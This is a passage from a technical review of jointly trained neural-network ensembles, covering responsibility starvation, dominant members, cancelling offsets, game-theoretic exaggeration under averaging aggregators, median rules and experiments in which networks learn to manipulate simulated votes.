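Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, call rⱼ the member's responsibility for that example, meaning its share of the total probability that the ensemble gives to the observed answer. The members' responsibilities for each example sum to one. Under independent training the slope is −(1/M)(1 − pⱼ), so joint training replaces the equal weight 1/M with rⱼ, which is larger for members that already give the observed answer more probability.

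Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the correct answer, for a total of 1.5. The upward push on each member's correct logit is then:

| Probability of the correct answer | Responsibility | Push in joint training | Push in independent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.300 |

The worst member needs the most correction, but in joint training it gets a fifth of what it would get alone. If its probability for the correct answer falls to 0.001, its responsibility and its corrective gradient both drop to about 0.0007, while independent training would give it a gradient of 0.333. Lin and colleagues call this loss of gradient as a member becomes more confidently wrong responsibility starvation. They prove that if every member settles on one answer with growing confidence, and at least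 one member is right on each example, the corrective gradient for the wrong members shrinks towards zero.

If an ensemble averages probabilities and one of three members is certain of the correct answer while the other two are certain of wrong ones, the averaged probability is only a third. The loss is then 1.10, although zero is attainable, and training slows down on a plateau before reaching a solution. In logit averaging, by contrast, members' outputs can shift freely as long as the shifts cancel, and those shifts leave the aggregate with no loss to reduce. Averaging probabilities does limit exaggeration, however, because the mean can reach 1 only if every member does.

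Cancellation is still possible where the correct answer is uncertain. For example, a label might be heads half the time. If one member always predicts heads with certainty and another always predicts tails with certainty, their aggregate loss is the same as if both had output 0.5, but each member's own loss is infinite whenever it is wrong.

The contrast also appears with numerical forecasts. Suppose the correct answer is 6 and two members output 6 and 10. If the aggregator averages the numbers and the outputs can move freely, joint training lowers both equally, to 4 and 8, so the member that was right becomes wrong. If each member instead reports a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centered on its number, and the aggregator averages the curves, the member at 10 has a responsibility of about 0.0003. The accurate member stays near 6, and the inaccurate one receives almost no training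 signal from this example.

Because all the members share one loss, a successful member gains nothing from the others' errors, even though its success reduces the correction they receive, which can look like rivalry.

Setting β slightly below 1 prevents the signal from vanishing. The member's share of the signal becomes βrⱼ + (1 − β)/M, which can't fall below (1 − β)/M. For the member at 0.001, setting β = 0.9 raises the push from 0.0007 to 0.034, a nearly 50-fold increase. It also helps if members start out giving the correct answer a reasonable probability. If each starts with at least 0.3, every responsibility in an ensemble of three starts at 0.1 or higher, even at β = 1.

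Lin and colleagues' proof about vanishing gradients assumes that the scores for different examples can change independently, but a real network's shared parameters link them. Many current optimisers also scale up their steps when gradients are uniformly small, so a member with vanishing gradients may recover sooner than the formula suggests. But this rescaling doesn't change the relative weights of the examples, so the ones the member gets most wrong still count least in its updates.

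## What jointly trained members do in experiments

Joint training beats independent training when the networks are very small. Large networks usually do better when each trains alone, even though joint training minimises the same loss used to judge the ensemble. Researchers disagree about the reason.

### Small networks gain and large networks lose

Webb and colleagues divided about 815,000 parameters among networks in several ways and tested them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. A single network with 1,024 hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output) misclassified 10.2% of the test pictures. When they split the units among 256 networks of four units each and trained those independently, the error was 16.3%. When they instead trained the 256 networks with a joint share β of 0.95, the error was 10.3%, and pure joint training did almost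 as well.

The ensemble's architecture helps explain this gain. Each network has one hidden layer and the aggregator averages the networks' logits, so the ensemble computes the same kind of function as one network with 1,024 hidden units, apart from a constant factor in the output weights. Joint training therefore effectively trains that large network, while independent training requires each small network to classify clothing on its own with four hidden units. The gap between the two methods nearly vanished with fewer and larger networks.

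The result reversed for DenseNets, deep image classifiers that were close to the best available at the time. The task was to classify images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Every ensemble filled about 12 gigabytes of memory, so ensembles with larger members had fewer of them. The test errors were as follows.

| β | 16 small DenseNets | 8 medium | 4 large |
|---|---|---|---|
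| 0 | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

Only the ensemble of small DenseNets gained from any joint training, and it did best at β = 0.5. Webb and colleagues then tested sizes between tiny networks and DenseNets, using ensembles of 16 convolutional networks. The best β fell smoothly as each network grew from 70,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Joint training seems to help members that can't do the task alone and to hurt those that can.

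Jeffares and colleagues found the same loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ensembles of three to ten members, using eight network designs, and independent training gave higher accuracy every time. Five ResNet-18 networks put the right class first for 68.1% of the test photographs after independent training and 62.7% after joint training. Across the eight designs, the gap ranged from 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points.

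These ensembles averaged probabilities and the DenseNets averaged logits, so the failure doesn't depend on which is averaged. Jeffares and colleagues point out that failure under probability averaging is also evidence against an older explanation, which attributed the failure to the identical gradients members receive when logits are averaged.

### One member dominates

Webb and colleagues found that in the jointly trained DenseNet ensembles, one member performed well by itself while all the others performed poorly, on both the training and test data. This pattern appeared abruptly at β = 1. In every trial, the member with the lowest error after three passes through the training data was the dominant one at the end. The ensemble of 256 tiny networks didn't show the pattern. In a jointly trained ensemble of ten convolutional networks, only one developed strong filters in its first layer, which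 responds to simple visual patterns.

When an ensemble averages logits, one member can determine the prediction because its logits can be arbitrarily large. Suppose there are four members and 100 classes, and one member puts the correct class 40 ahead of every other class while the other three output only zeros. The averaged lead is 10, which gives the correct class a probability of more than 99%. The aggregate then has almost no error left on that example, so all four members receive a gradient close to zero, including the three that have learned nothing.

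Webb and colleagues suggest that dominance explains the poor DenseNet results. This is plausible because an ensemble with only one competent member loses most of the benefit of averaging. But the dominant member gains nothing from the others' failure, because all members share the same loss and it was just the first to reduce it.

### Large offsets that cancel

Jeffares and colleagues looked for what they call learner collusion in four small regression datasets, which covered chemical accumulation in living tissue, air temperature, the performance of Facebook posts and the age of abalone. Their ensembles had five to twenty small networks, and they repeated each experiment ten times for values of β from 0 to 1. They reasoned that three things should follow if jointly trained members shift their outputs in opposite directions.

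On the test data, the spread stayed fairly low for most values of β and then rose sharply as β approached 1. There, as expected, it was often well above the aggregate's squared error. In those cases, the members were further from their own average than that average was from the correct answer.

Removing each member's constant offset should also shrink the spread. To test this, the researchers measured each member's average difference from the aggregate and subtracted it from all of that member's outputs. These corrections sum to zero across members, so they leave the aggregate unchanged. At β = 1, they typically removed around half of the spread.

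That half of the spread didn't depend on the inputs, so it can't have been useful disagreement about particular cases. The other half could be real differences in what the members learned or shifts that cancel on each example separately. Subtracting a constant doesn't distinguish between the two.

Finally, the ensemble should fail when members are removed, because their outputs no longer offset those of the remaining members. The researchers removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, a hundred times for each ensemble. The error rose steeply when β was close to 1 and hardly at all at other values.

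For squared error, however, this last result follows from the first. If k of the M members remain, chosen at random, the expected loss rises by

spread × (M − k) / (k(M − 1))

In the toy ensemble with outputs of 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 6, removing one member leaves a mean of 4, 5 or 6. This raises the average loss from 1 to 1.67, which matches the increase given by the formula, 2.67 × 1/4 = 0.67. Dropping members shows how much a large spread raises the loss in practice, but it adds no evidence about what caused the spread.

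Webb and colleagues saw the same fragility in classification. After pure joint training, their ensemble of 256 tiny networks lost accuracy quickly when some were removed. Giving the members' own losses 1% of the weight (β = 0.99) made the networks rely on each other less. The complete ensemble was as accurate as with pure joint training, and it stayed so with more than half of the networks removed.

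A large spread doesn't always harm the full ensemble. On the Facebook data, the spread grew as it did on the other datasets, but the aggregate's test error barely changed. Jeffares and colleagues think this is because a single input contains nearly all the useful information, so real disagreement among members would have helped little.

They blame overfitting for the cases where joint training does harm. They argue that members can inflate their spread on the training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. To support this, they compared jointly and independently trained ensembles on CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10 over 100 passes through the data. The gap between test loss and training loss grew considerably larger under joint training but levelled off under independent training.

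### Members that stop learning

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues reported a case that overfitting can't explain. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a frozen language model. Each ensemble had eight adapters on one model, and the aggregator averaged the adapters' probabilities for each answer to a multiple-choice question. The training set contained 170,300 questions from eight benchmarks.

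The researchers compared pure joint training, independent training and blends of the two. They use β for the weight on the members' own losses, so β = 0.1 corresponds to a joint share of 0.9 in this report. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the losses on the training questions were as follows.

| β | Aggregate's loss | Average member loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.261 | 4.366 |
| 0.99 | 0.157 | 0.384 |
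| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.061 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Pure joint training ended with the highest value of the loss it was minimising, while independent training, whose gradient ignores the aggregate, ended with the lowest. Overfitting would have lowered the training loss and raised the test loss, so the problem must have been in the optimisation itself. At β = 1, the spread was 4.1, about 16 times the aggregate's loss. Most of it came from two of the eight adapters, whose average losses were about 17 and 13, compared with 1.39 for guessing evenly among four answers.

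Lin and colleagues attribute this to responsibility starvation, in which members that are confidently wrong lose corrective signal. In the adapters for another model, Llama 3.2-3B, a member's responsibility for a test question was below 1% in 32% of cases after pure joint training, compared with 6% at β = 0.9.

The starved adapters answered questions poorly on their own. On a benchmark that asks how an everyday scene continues, three of the eight gave the same letter every time. Across the benchmarks, all eight had a higher loss than they would have had by assigning equal probability to every answer. Their average accuracy was 60%, but their combined accuracy was 78%.

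A member can have low responsibility because another member already has the answer and the ensemble fits well, so low responsibility alone doesn't prove there is a problem. An intervention by Lin and colleagues provides better evidence. They took the Llama 3.2-3B adapters after one pass of pure joint training and continued training two copies, one still at β = 1 and the other switched to 0.9. Within about 20 steps, the members' losses in the switched copy had drawn close together, and its aggregate training loss had fallen below that of the β = 1 copy, which was still minimising that loss directly. Each condition was run only once, but the effect was large.

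Under pure joint training, doubling the number of adapters from 8 to 16 roughly doubled the share of starved cases and raised the test loss from 0.61 to 0.96. At β = 0.9, the same change lowered the test loss slightly, from 0.43 to 0.39.

A smaller experiment shows what joint training could achieve if the members didn't get stuck. It uses points in a square divided into four quarters. The label is always 0 in one quarter, always 1 in the opposite quarter, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the other two. No single logistic regression, a simple classifier with one straight boundary, can represent this pattern, but two with different boundaries can if their predictions are averaged with equal weight.

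Members trained alone all settle near the same compromise, with a test loss of 0.475. Pure joint training can find the division of labour, and the runs that found it reached a test loss of 0.362. With eight members, however, 14 of 24 runs were stuck at other solutions when the researchers first checked, and 9 were still stuck after five times as long. At β = 0.99, all 24 runs found the division of labour quickly, but their test loss was slightly higher, at 0.376.

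In the stuck runs, the members that had gone wrong misclassified 45% of the training points. Their responsibility was below 1% on 94% of those errors, so the points that should have corrected them had little effect on their training.

### Extreme outputs that help

Joint training can work very well with capable networks. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case, in decoding speech from magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. A single recording is so noisy that researchers combine many recordings of the same sound.

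In their version of joint training, one network processes each recording in a group separately, the aggregator averages the resulting logits, and the loss depends only on that average. The recordings take the place of the ensemble members. The main alternatives were to train on single recordings and average the predicted probabilities afterwards, or to average the raw recordings before the network sees them. The scores below are accuracies averaged over the classes.

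| Task | Single training, probabilities averaged | Raw recordings averaged | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 speech sounds, groups of 100 | 0.113 | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| 39 speech sounds, groups of 10 | 0.076 | 0.176 | 0.241 |
| Voiced or unvoiced sound, groups of 10 | 0.508 | 0.780 | 0.794 |
| Ten frequent words, groups of 10 | 0.400 | 0.544 | 0.564 |
| Ten imagined digits, groups of 10 | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.418 |

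The rise from 0.113 to 0.641 overstates the effect of joint training, because the two methods differ in their aggregator as well as their loss. Averaging probabilities works badly for the speech sounds. The network trained on single recordings was so unsure of each one that its averaged prediction for every group was effectively limited to the four most common sounds. Averaging the same network's logits might have worked much better. The gain over averaging the raw recordings, from 0.565 to 0.641, is a more cautious measure and still substantial.

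Joint training also made the individual outputs far more extreme. Özdogan and colleagues found that the highest logit for a recording exceeded the average logit by 5 to 11 times as much as after single training. On the word task, the jointly trained network gave its top answer for a single recording an average probability of 87%, compared with 32% after single training, although its accuracy on single recordings was lower (27% against 31%). Its calibration error rose from 0.05 to 0.63 on single recordings but fell from 0.27 to 0.16 on groups of ten.

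Much of this exaggeration may compensate for the averaging. Suppose ten recordings provide independent evidence, and each favours one word over another by two to one. The odds multiply, so together the recordings favour that word by about a thousand to one. But if each logit reflects only its own recording, the average still gives two to one. To get the group's answer right, the network has to output odds of a thousand to one for each recording, which means logits ten times too large. This explanation is an inference, but it predicts roughly the amount of exaggeration that the researchers found for groups of ten.

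It can't account for the higher accuracy, though, because multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change which answer ranks first. Özdogan and colleagues suspect that the joint loss also improves the learning process. Even on single recordings, the jointly trained network was somewhat more accurate on the speech sounds (0.060 against 0.052) and on voicing (0.600 against 0.553).

The ranking reverses for imagined digits, a task in which a participant silently said a digit instead of listening to an audiobook. Joint training scored 0.418, while the method that did worst everywhere else scored 0.526. Joint training was also worse calibrated, even for groups. Özdogan and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the structure of the task. The digits also had the smallest training set, with 10,000 recordings, or 1,000 groups of ten, so overfitting of the kind Jeffares and colleagues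 describe is another possible reason for the reversal.

Members can also get worse individually while the ensemble improves, even without exaggerations that cancel out. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (Krieg, Bezner and ten Brink, 2026) trained ten decoders to recover messages from noisy signals. Every decoder proposes a message, and the aggregator picks the most likely valid proposal. During training, each noisy signal updates only the decoder that handles it best.

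At one noise level, the ensemble's failure rate fell from 0.81% to 0.28%, although each decoder failed more often on its own than before. The decoders had come to fail on different messages. Of the messages on which at least one decoder in a pair failed, both failed on 88.5% at the start and 31.5% after training, averaged over the pairs.

This training rule gives the losing decoders little or no gradient by design. It works because the aggregator selects one proposal, so a bad proposal usually does no harm when a good one is available. If the aggregator instead averages eight members' probabilities and one member is certain of a wrong answer, the averaged probability of the right answer can't exceed 7/8, however good the other seven are. The decoder result shows that weak members alone don't prove that joint training has failed, but it doesn't show that giving some members so little gradient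 is harmless when the aggregator averages.

### Do the members collude?

Özdogan and colleagues reject the claim by Jeffares and colleagues that joint training rewards members for moving apart. They are right, because the joint loss does not change when shifts in members' predictions cancel out in the aggregate. They add that independent training imposes the extra constraint, since it penalises spread even when the aggregate is right.

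Indifference is enough to explain the offsets in the regression tests. Each network adds an adjustable constant to its output, and under pure joint training these constants move together, so any initial difference between them remains. Independent training would correct each constant separately.

Özdogan and colleagues treat their success as evidence against the whole explanation, because the spread their network learned was useful on new data. Their result doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because their ensemble is one network that processes every recording, so it can't give the recordings fixed opposite offsets. If it adds 4 to a logit, it adds 4 for every recording, so the average also rises by 4 and the loss penalises the error. Nor can it raise one recording's logit because another's has fallen, since it processes each recording without information about the rest.

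This point about the shared network is an inference from the design. The brain recordings have no counterpart to the constant offsets that made up about half of the spread in the regression tests. So joint training can produce useful extreme outputs, though separate networks may still develop offsets that don't help.

Starvation doesn't explain every case either, because all members' outputs received the same gradient in the regression tests and the DenseNet ensembles. The weaker DenseNets probably stopped learning because the dominant one had left little error to correct.

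Starvation may have contributed to the failures on ImageNet and CIFAR, where the ensembles did average probabilities. The wider gap between test and training loss on CIFAR fits overfitting better, but the gap alone isn't conclusive because it doesn't show how low the training loss went. Lin and colleagues measured the training loss directly, which makes their case for an optimisation failure more convincing than the case for overfitting, at least for adapters on language models.

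The experiments found exaggeration but no manipulation. "Collusion" is a poor word for this behavior because it normally means that parties coordinate, often in secret, to gain at someone else's expense. Here no member gains from a cancelling shift, and no other member loses. Each network follows the gradient it receives without any information about what the others intend, if networks can intend anything.

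After pure joint training, disagreement between members can be a very poor indicator of the ensemble's uncertainty, although people often use it as one. An ensemble can have a small error even when its members' predictions are very widely spread, and it can look diverse when those predictions differ mainly by constants.

### Keeping β below 1

In all three studies that varied β, the problems were concentrated near β = 1, so the obvious remedy is to leave the members' own losses a small weight. Lin and colleagues recommend such a blend whenever there is a reason to train jointly. In their runs, joint training took between 0.84 and 1.14 times as long as independent training.

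Their test accuracies, averaged over the eight benchmarks, were as follows.

| Language model | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 36.8% | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 78.3% | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 79.6% | 81.4% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Moving from 1 to 0.9 helped every model. But independent training was about as accurate as the blend for three of the models and clearly more accurate for the fourth, so there is little reason to train these adapters jointly if only accuracy matters. The blend did produce better probabilities for the three larger models, where its test loss was lower than that of independent training, for example 0.43 against 0.45 for Llama 3.2-3B.

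The weight that members' own losses need seems to depend on how good the members are at the start. The two Qwen models came within one percentage point of independent training at β = 0.99, Llama 3.2-3B needed 0.9, and Llama 3.2-1B didn't come that close with any blend. Lin and colleagues expected this order, because a member that already gives correct answers a fair probability can't be starved of gradient on them. But starting competence can't be the whole explanation, because the two Llama models ended far apart after starting with the same average probability for the correct answer, 0.40.

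The weakest model suffered most here, whereas the weakest networks had the most to gain in the experiments of Webb and colleagues. A network with four hidden units can't learn to recognise clothing well alone, however long it trains, so it needs the others. But Llama 3.2-1B can learn the task alone, as its 75.5% shows, although it starts out close to guessing. The aggregators were also different. Webb and colleagues averaged the small networks' logits, while this experiment averaged the adapters' probabilities.

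A lower β doesn't guarantee success. Llama 3.2-1B reached 70.8% at β = 0.8 but only 37.3% at 0.7, about the level of the untrained model, even though the members' own losses had more weight at the lower value. One run per setting is too few to tell whether 0.7 is a bad value for that model or the run was unlucky.

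## Members with different targets behind one average

Joint training gives every member the same loss. If each member instead has its own target for the aggregate, the gradient of its loss can reward manipulation. For a mean, the mathematics is simple enough to derive the outcome exactly.

### The affine mechanism game

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, study a game in which each player reports a value from the same bounded range. The aggregator adds the reports up with positive weights:

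x̂ = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ⋯ + w_M x_M

The first term is a constant that no player controls. If the constant is zero and every weight is 1/M, the aggregate x̂ is the ordinary mean. Player i has a target tᵢ, and its loss is (x̂ − tᵢ)², the squared distance between the aggregate and that target.

The players in the paper are rational agents, but the same losses can train networks. A member's output affects its loss only through the aggregate, which moves by wᵢ when the output moves by 1. By the chain rule, the slope of member i's loss with respect to its own output is

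2wᵢ(x̂ − tᵢ)

Independent training would stop once a member's output reached its target. Here, training lowers a member's output as long as the aggregate is above that member's target, however low the output already is. The slope depends on the other members only through the aggregate.

### One potential for all the members

In many games, players who each descend their own loss can chase one another in circles and never settle. That can't happen here, because all the slopes come from a single function:

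φ = x̂² − 2(w₁t₁x₁ + w₂t₂x₂ + ⋯ + w_M t_M x_M)

The slope of φ with respect to xᵢ is 2wᵢx̂ − 2wᵢtᵢ = 2wᵢ(x̂ − tᵢ), which is also the slope of member i's own loss. So when one member alone changes its report, φ changes by exactly as much as that member's loss. Game theorists call such a function a potential.

Li and colleagues show that φ is convex, so it has no false minima, and that its minima within the allowed range are exactly the game's pure Nash equilibria, where no player can lower its loss by changing only its own report. If all the members take small gradient steps on their own losses at the same time, and the designer clips any output that leaves the range, then together they perform gradient descent on φ and end up at an equilibrium.

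This argument treats the outputs as free variables. If the members are networks with separate parameters, each member's gradient still comes from φ, by the chain rule through that member's output. But φ may not be convex in the parameters, so the networks can get stuck at a poorer solution or fail to exaggerate consistently across examples.

### Three pairs of targets

When two members have equal weights and their outputs must lie between 0 and 10, the two-player closed-form solutions that Li and colleagues derive give the following results.

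| Targets | Honest mean | Equilibrium outputs | Equilibrium mean | Losses if honest | Losses at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 5.5 | 0 and 10 | 5 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 1 and 4 |
| 6 and 8 | 7 | 2 and 10 | 6 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | any pair with a mean of 6 | 6 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Gradient descent reaches the first equilibrium in two stages. From honest outputs of 4 and 7, the slopes are 1.5 and −1.5, so training lowers the first output as fast as it raises the second. The mean stays at 5.5 until the second output reaches its limit of 10 and the first reaches 1. The first member's slope is still 1.5, so its output keeps falling to 0. The second can't rise any further to offset this, so the mean falls to 5.

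During this descent, φ falls from −34.75 to −45 but the sum of the two losses rises from 4.5 to 5, so the members are jointly minimising φ rather than their total loss.

With targets of 6 and 8, the second member again reaches its output limit first. The first member's output keeps falling until the mean equals its own target of 6, and stops at 2, four below that target.

When the targets are equal, the setup reduces to joint training, where any pair of outputs whose mean equals the target has zero loss. Outputs of 2 and 10 are an equilibrium for targets of 6 and 6 as well as for targets of 6 and 8. In the first case the exaggeration harms neither member, but in the second it leaves the member whose target is 8 with a loss of 4.

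The permitted range of outputs strongly affects which member gains. With targets of 4 and 7, the outcome is 5 if outputs can run from 0 to 10. If they can run from −10 to 10, the outputs settle at −2 and 10 and the outcome is 4. If they can run from 0 to 20, the outputs settle at 0 and 14 and the outcome is 7. A designer who chooses the range for numerical convenience therefore also chooses which member the outcome favors. Without any limits there is no equilibrium, and if the members start honestly at 4 and 7, their outputs move apart forever around a mean of 5.5.

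### All but one go to the limit

The general theorem, for any number of players, is that if all the targets differ, at most one player's report lies inside the permitted range in equilibrium and all the others are at its edge. A report inside the range can be at rest only if its slope is zero, which means that the aggregate equals that player's target. Two reports can't both be inside the range, because the aggregate would then have to equal two different targets at once.

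If a member's equilibrium output is strictly inside the range, that member always gets its target, even if the target is not a moderate one. Suppose three members have targets of 1, 2 and 3, and the range is again 0 to 10. The honest mean is 2, but the equilibrium outputs are 0, 0 and 9, so the outcome is 3. The two lower members are already at 0 and can't pull the mean down any further, while the third has enough room to pull it up to 3.

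The theorem also covers reports that are lists of numbers. If each number has its own fixed range, the game splits into a separate game for each position in the list. If a player has no target but a loss that keeps falling as the aggregate moves in one direction, it reports the limit of its range in that direction, whatever the others do.

Economists had solved the one-dimensional game two decades earlier. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) studies public decisions set by a weighted average of votes. In Ontario and Saskatchewan, for example, households could direct their property taxes to either public or separate Catholic schools, so the split of the money was an average of their choices, weighted by tax paid. The paper proves that the outcome is unique and that nearly everyone votes for one of the two extremes. The proof assumes only that,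 on either side of their favourite outcome, voters prefer outcomes closer to it, so it doesn't require squared loss.

They also found that, with equal weights, the outcome is the median of the M targets and M − 1 evenly spaced points in the range. With two targets, the only extra point is 5. Targets of 4 and 7 give 5, the median of 4, 5 and 7, and targets of 6 and 8 give 6, the median of 5, 6 and 8. With unequal weights, the extra points are running totals of the weights, starting from the voter with the highest target.

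### Members that don't know the others' targets

So far each player has either known everyone's targets or had time to adjust to the resulting aggregate. A network has neither advantage on a new example if the targets change between examples and it receives only its own. It has to learn one rule for converting its target into an output, and that rule must do well on average against the others' rules.

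Li and colleagues derive the best such rule for players who know only how the others' targets are distributed. Each player subtracts the contribution it expects from everyone else from its own target, then divides the remainder by its own weight, wᵢ. It reports the result, or the nearest limit if the result falls outside the allowed range. Within the range, the report changes 1/wᵢ times as fast as the target, so a player with less influence exaggerates more.

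Suppose there are two equally weighted members, and each target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The other member's expected output is 5, which contributes 2.5 to the mean, so the rule for a member with target t is to output 2t − 5. A member with a target of 4 outputs 3, and one with a target of 7 outputs 9. The mean is then 6, whereas it would be 5 if each member knew the other's target. With ten members, the output under the rule changes by ten for each change of one in the target, so a member reports something other than 0 or 10 only if its target is between 4.5 and 5.5, which happens in a tenth of cases.

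Gradient training should also lead to these rules. Averaging φ over the training examples gives a potential for the members' average losses, so the argument about simultaneous descent still applies. This is an inference from the theory, and it assumes the networks are flexible enough to learn the rules.

In large groups, the lack of information hardly matters. *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) proved that as the largest weight shrinks towards zero, almost all voters choose an extreme. When voters' tastes and weights are random draws from the same population, the outcome also approaches the one under full information. If all voters' targets follow the same distribution, independently of their weights, the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 is the point x at which the share of voters with targets above x equals x.

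### Giving honesty some weight

A small weight on the members' own losses, which helped under joint training, also limits manipulation. Suppose each member's loss is β times the aggregate's squared distance from that member's target, plus 1 − β times its own output's squared distance from the same target. With targets of 4 and 7 and β = 0.5, the outputs reach equilibrium at 3.25 and 7.75. Both members still exaggerate, but the mean is 5.5, the same as if each had output its own target.

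Adding up the members' equilibrium conditions shows that, in general, the exaggerations of equally weighted members cancel exactly if no output has reached a limit. In the example, an output first reaches a limit at β = 0.8, where the outputs are 1 and 10. As β rises above 0.8, the mean falls from 5.5 towards 5. So manipulation shifts the outcome when one member reaches a limit before another, and a moderate β prevents this.

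### The median

A different aggregator can remove the incentive. Suppose three members have targets of 4, 5 and 9, and the aggregator takes the median. Honest reports give 5. The member with the target of 9 gains nothing by reporting 10, because the median stays at 5, and if it reports less than 5, the median moves further from 9. No member can do better than by reporting its target, whatever the others report. Aggregators with this property are called strategyproof.

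As Li and colleagues recount, Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that when preferences have a single peak, the strategyproof rules are exactly the generalised medians, which take the median of the real votes and some fixed "phantom" votes. With equal weights, the evenly spaced points in Renault and Trannoy's formula are phantom votes. For example, a designer who collected honest targets of 4 and 7 and took their median with a phantom vote at 5 would get the same outcome as averaging the reports of two members that exaggerate as far as they can.

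The median is strategyproof, so honesty is a best choice for each member, but gradient training may not find it because only the middle report receives a gradient. Suppose that three members output 3, 5 and 8 and their targets are 9, 5 and 8. The median is 5, which matches the middle member's target, and the other two members have zero gradients, so training stops. Yet the first member would gain by reporting its target of 9, because the median would rise to 8. Gradient descent misses this because it follows only the effects of small changes, and a small increase from 3 leaves the median at 5. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to be honest is present but hidden.

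Members combined by a median therefore need another source of accuracy. The simplest approach is to train each member alone and take the median afterwards, which is how developers usually use medians. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations by language models, takes the median of three model judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't set the score. Choosing a median over a mean affects scores even without manipulation. In a comparison of 168,383 three-judge scores, more than half of the scores in two of the test's dimensions would have changed by more than 0.05 if the mean had been used. For example, if two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67.

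### Networks that learn to manipulate votes

Voting is as open to manipulation as averaging. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, states that if three or more candidates can win, every deterministic voting rule other than a dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for an insincere ballot. Gradient descent can't learn to cast such ballots through the vote itself, because a vote gives no useful gradient. Researchers can instead use a smooth substitute for the vote, have the networks learn from rewards, or compute the best ballots in advance and train the networks to pick them.

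Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) took this last approach in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*. They trained more than 100,000 small networks of 26 sizes to vote in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network controlled one voter, and all the others voted sincerely. Its inputs were that voter's true preferences and limited information about the electorate, and its output was a probability for every possible ranking (720 with six candidates). Training rewarded it for giving high probability to the rankings a search had found to be optimal.

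The eight voting rules included plurality, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, and instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places. Under the Borda rule, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower. Minimax chooses the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle also uses head-to-head results.

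Holliday and colleagues measured success by the average gain over sincere voting, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. They chose this over the frequency of manipulation because many insincere ballots do no better than a sincere one. They compared the networks' gain with that of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot. The results depended heavily on the information the networks were given.

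| Information about the electorate | What the networks could do with it |
|---|---|
| First-place votes for each candidate | With six candidates, profit clearly only under plurality |
| Ranking of candidates by first-place votes | About as useful as the vote counts for manipulating plurality |
| Winner of each head-to-head contest | Profit under all eight rules, in two of the three models of the electorate |
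| Margin of each head-to-head contest | Little more than with the winners alone, except under Borda and a rule that falls back on it |
| Order of the margins by size | About as useful as the exact margins for manipulating those two rules |
| Winner if everyone votes sincerely | 30–40% of the ideal gain under instant runoff, but little or no gain under Minimax and Split Cycle |

Borda was highly manipulable, even by fairly small networks. Instant runoff was much more resistant, although an ideal manipulator does well against it. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. In the third model, which places voters and candidates at random points on a plane, even the best networks couldn't profit from manipulation under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule.

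These experiments show that networks can learn to manipulate votes with partial information. They are weaker evidence on whether an ensemble member would start doing so by itself, because the training labels already contained the answers. They also don't show what happens when several voters manipulate at once.

*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) came closer to that situation by using a smooth aggregator. One network turned all the voters' scores for the candidates into each candidate's probability of winning. A second, the strategy network, turned a voter's true preferences into the scores the voter submitted. Gradient descent trained the strategy network to increase each voter's own expected benefit. The gradient passed back through the first network, whose weights stayed fixed during this training.

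All the strategic voters shared the strategy network, so the full gradient would have trained it to adjust all the ballots for those voters' joint benefit. To prevent this, the researchers cut off the gradient of each voter's benefit at every other voter's scores. Each ballot was then rewarded only for what it did for its own voter, as in the affine game.

On average, a fifth of the voters in each election used the strategy network and the rest voted honestly. Against an aggregator trained only on honest votes, the strategic voters reduced their losses but also reduced the welfare of the electorate as a whole, even when they knew only their own preferences. Training the aggregator alongside the strategy network made it more resistant, but voters who were told how an honest election would end could still sometimes exploit it. Of the experiments with learned models, this is the clearest case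 of gradient training producing manipulation in the sense used here. Unlike in an ordinary ensemble, the aggregator is itself a learned network, and the voters have preferences to promote instead of a question to answer.

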